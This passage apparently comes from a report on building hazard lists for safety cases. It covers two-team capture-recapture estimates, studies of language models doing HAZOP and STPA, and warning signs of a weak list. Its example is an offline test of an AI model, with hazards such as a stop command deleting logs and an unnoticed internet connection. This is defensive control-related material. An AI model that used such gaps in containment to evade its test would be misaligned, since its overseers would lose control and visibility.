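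The contractors worked from the same requirements and safety standard, and both used HAZOP, checklists and experience of similar projects. Their estimate is therefore more likely to be too low, and 47 is safer to read as a minimum. An AI company may find more hazards by using two different methods, but it then won't know which error is larger. If two teams use the same method, the company at least knows that their estimate is probably too low.

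When the lists are short, one debatable match can change the estimate substantially. In the offline test, the infrastructure engineer listed eight hazards and the HAZOP team listed nine, with five in common. Together they found 12 of an estimated 14.4 hazards, which leaves an estimated 2.4 missing. One of the engineer's hazards was that the results exist only on the model's machine, and one of the HAZOP team's was that the stop command deletes the logs. If these are counted as the same hazard, they found 11 of an estimated 12, and the estimated number missing falls to 1.

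A second team also takes a lot of work. Each contractor spent about 350 hours on its preliminary hazard list, safety criteria and initial safety case. A company that can't spare the time can track when new hazards appear, as Caseley and colleagues suggest. If people are still adding serious hazards in the week before the test, the list probably isn't finished.

### Language models as additional analysts

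A language model seems able to do the work of a second team quickly. Liang and Sin (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation*, report a workflow that writes about 200 HAZOP rows in 20 minutes. They had few industrial worksheets to check the results against, so they relied on comparisons between workflows and on expert opinion.

A model's worksheet can closely resemble an expert's even when most of its scenarios are invalid. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same plant diagram and compared their worksheets with one that experts had prepared. All four scored above 86% for similarity, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid. The models mostly proposed procedures as safeguards, with few changes to the equipment. They were GPT-4o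 and others of its generation, so current models may do much better.

*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a test based on 3,000 hazard assessments from the car industry, found that newer models still had trouble. Nine models, including GPT-5.5, received a driving situation in which a car produces unintended drive force, and described what could happen. When asked for a direct answer, all nine scored above 0.95 out of 1 for naming the people at risk, but none scored above 0.20 for reconstructing the chain of events. The paper still concludes that models often write plausible hazard descriptions, but a plausible description may not fit the situation. In one example, a model left out that the vehicle ahead was 33 metres away.

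The models were also poor at rating risk, which is another reason to leave the ratings to people. Of the cases that needed special safety measures, they wrongly rated 14.9% as needing none, and asking them to write out their reasoning first raised this to 41.0%. The test provides less evidence about discovering hazards, because every case began with the same known malfunction.

Results on using language models for STPA are mixed. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that models completed STPA tasks with high accuracy. *Large language models powered system safety assessment* (Kaya, Bovell and Sujan, 2025) found that ChatGPT and Gemini, when carrying out analyses on their own, failed to apply systems thinking or build on their earlier answers. The difference may be because models handle single steps better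 than a whole analysis. Mylius argues that dividing an analysis into clearly defined tasks makes it easier to use models.

For every command, the tool that Tetteh and colleagues built creates a blank for each of the four ways the command could be unsafe, and the model has to fill the blank or explain why it doesn't apply. Even so, the average number of unsafe control actions per system ranged from 45 to 183 across five models. The model also draws the control structure, so if it leaves out a controller, the tool creates no blanks for that controller.

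Asking a model repeatedly can produce more hazards, but also more false ones. In *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026), precision on STPA tasks fell steadily as the number of queries rose. Several independent checks removed false entries with less risk of rejecting real ones than a single check did.

Two models aren't two independent teams either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models are both wrong, they often give the same answer, and that this happens more with more accurate models. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 across 568 questions. One likely reason is that all three companies train on large parts of the public internet. A hazard that people rarely write about online could be missing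 from every model's list.

Researchers disagree more about open-ended answers, which resemble hazard lists more closely. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that different models give strikingly similar answers. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that any answers to the same question will have something in common. After allowing for this, they still found some extra similarity, but changing the prompt made the answers more varied. In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026), the average similarity was 0.857 between answers from the same model and 0.750 between answers from different models, so switching models adds more variety than asking the same one again.

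None of these studies measured overlap between hazard lists. But if models tend to miss the same hazards, c is positive, and a capture-recapture estimate from two models will be too low. Models are more useful for adding candidate hazards than for estimating how many remain. For the offline test, the company could use models from different developers and give each a different viewpoint, such as that of a stranger whose server is attacked. Someone who knows the test then has to check every entry.

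People should finish their own lists before they see a model's. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) argues that engineers who start from a model's list adopt its way of dividing up the problem, spend most of their time checking its entries, and doubt any hazard it leaves out. Managers who see a draft appear in minutes may also shorten the schedule. In Siddique's calculation, an expert who would find 85% of hazards alone finds 68% when reviewing a draft from a model that finds 65%. If the expert goes first and the model then looks for gaps, together they find 90%. Siddique chose the inputs for illustration, so these figures show how the effects could add up but don't measure their size.

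### Signs of a weak list

A reviewer who wasn't at the sessions can still look for warning signs, preferably with the original lists and a record of when each entry appeared.

The easiest warning sign to spot is a list with only technical causes. De Jong expects at least half of the hazards to involve people. In the model cards that Rao and colleagues studied, malicious use made up 4% of the risks that developers mentioned, but 22% of the incidents in the database. A list for the offline test that covers firewall rules but not who checks them has the same weakness. Vague entries are another warning sign. Some developers wrote only that a model "makes mistakes", which gives an engineer nothing to fix. Many had copied their text, and 96% of the risk sections exactly duplicated others. A reviewer can compare the list with the one for the previous test to see whether anyone has thought about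 the new model.

A list that records no dissent also deserves scrutiny. Two competent contractors disagreed about the severity of a third of their shared hazards, so complete agreement among a test designer, an infrastructure engineer and a run operator is unlikely. One person may have written the list, or someone may have removed the objections, and the original lists should show which happened.

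The record should also show what people added after prompting. Most of the students whom Bond and colleagues warned added something, so if nobody on a test team did, the team probably treated the second request as a formality.

Finally, the reviewer can check the list against past incidents. After the break-ins of 2026, a team listing hazards for an offline test has little excuse for omitting an unnoticed internet connection. But a list that contains only known incidents is also suspicious, especially for a new kind of test, because the team may have simply copied the incident reports.
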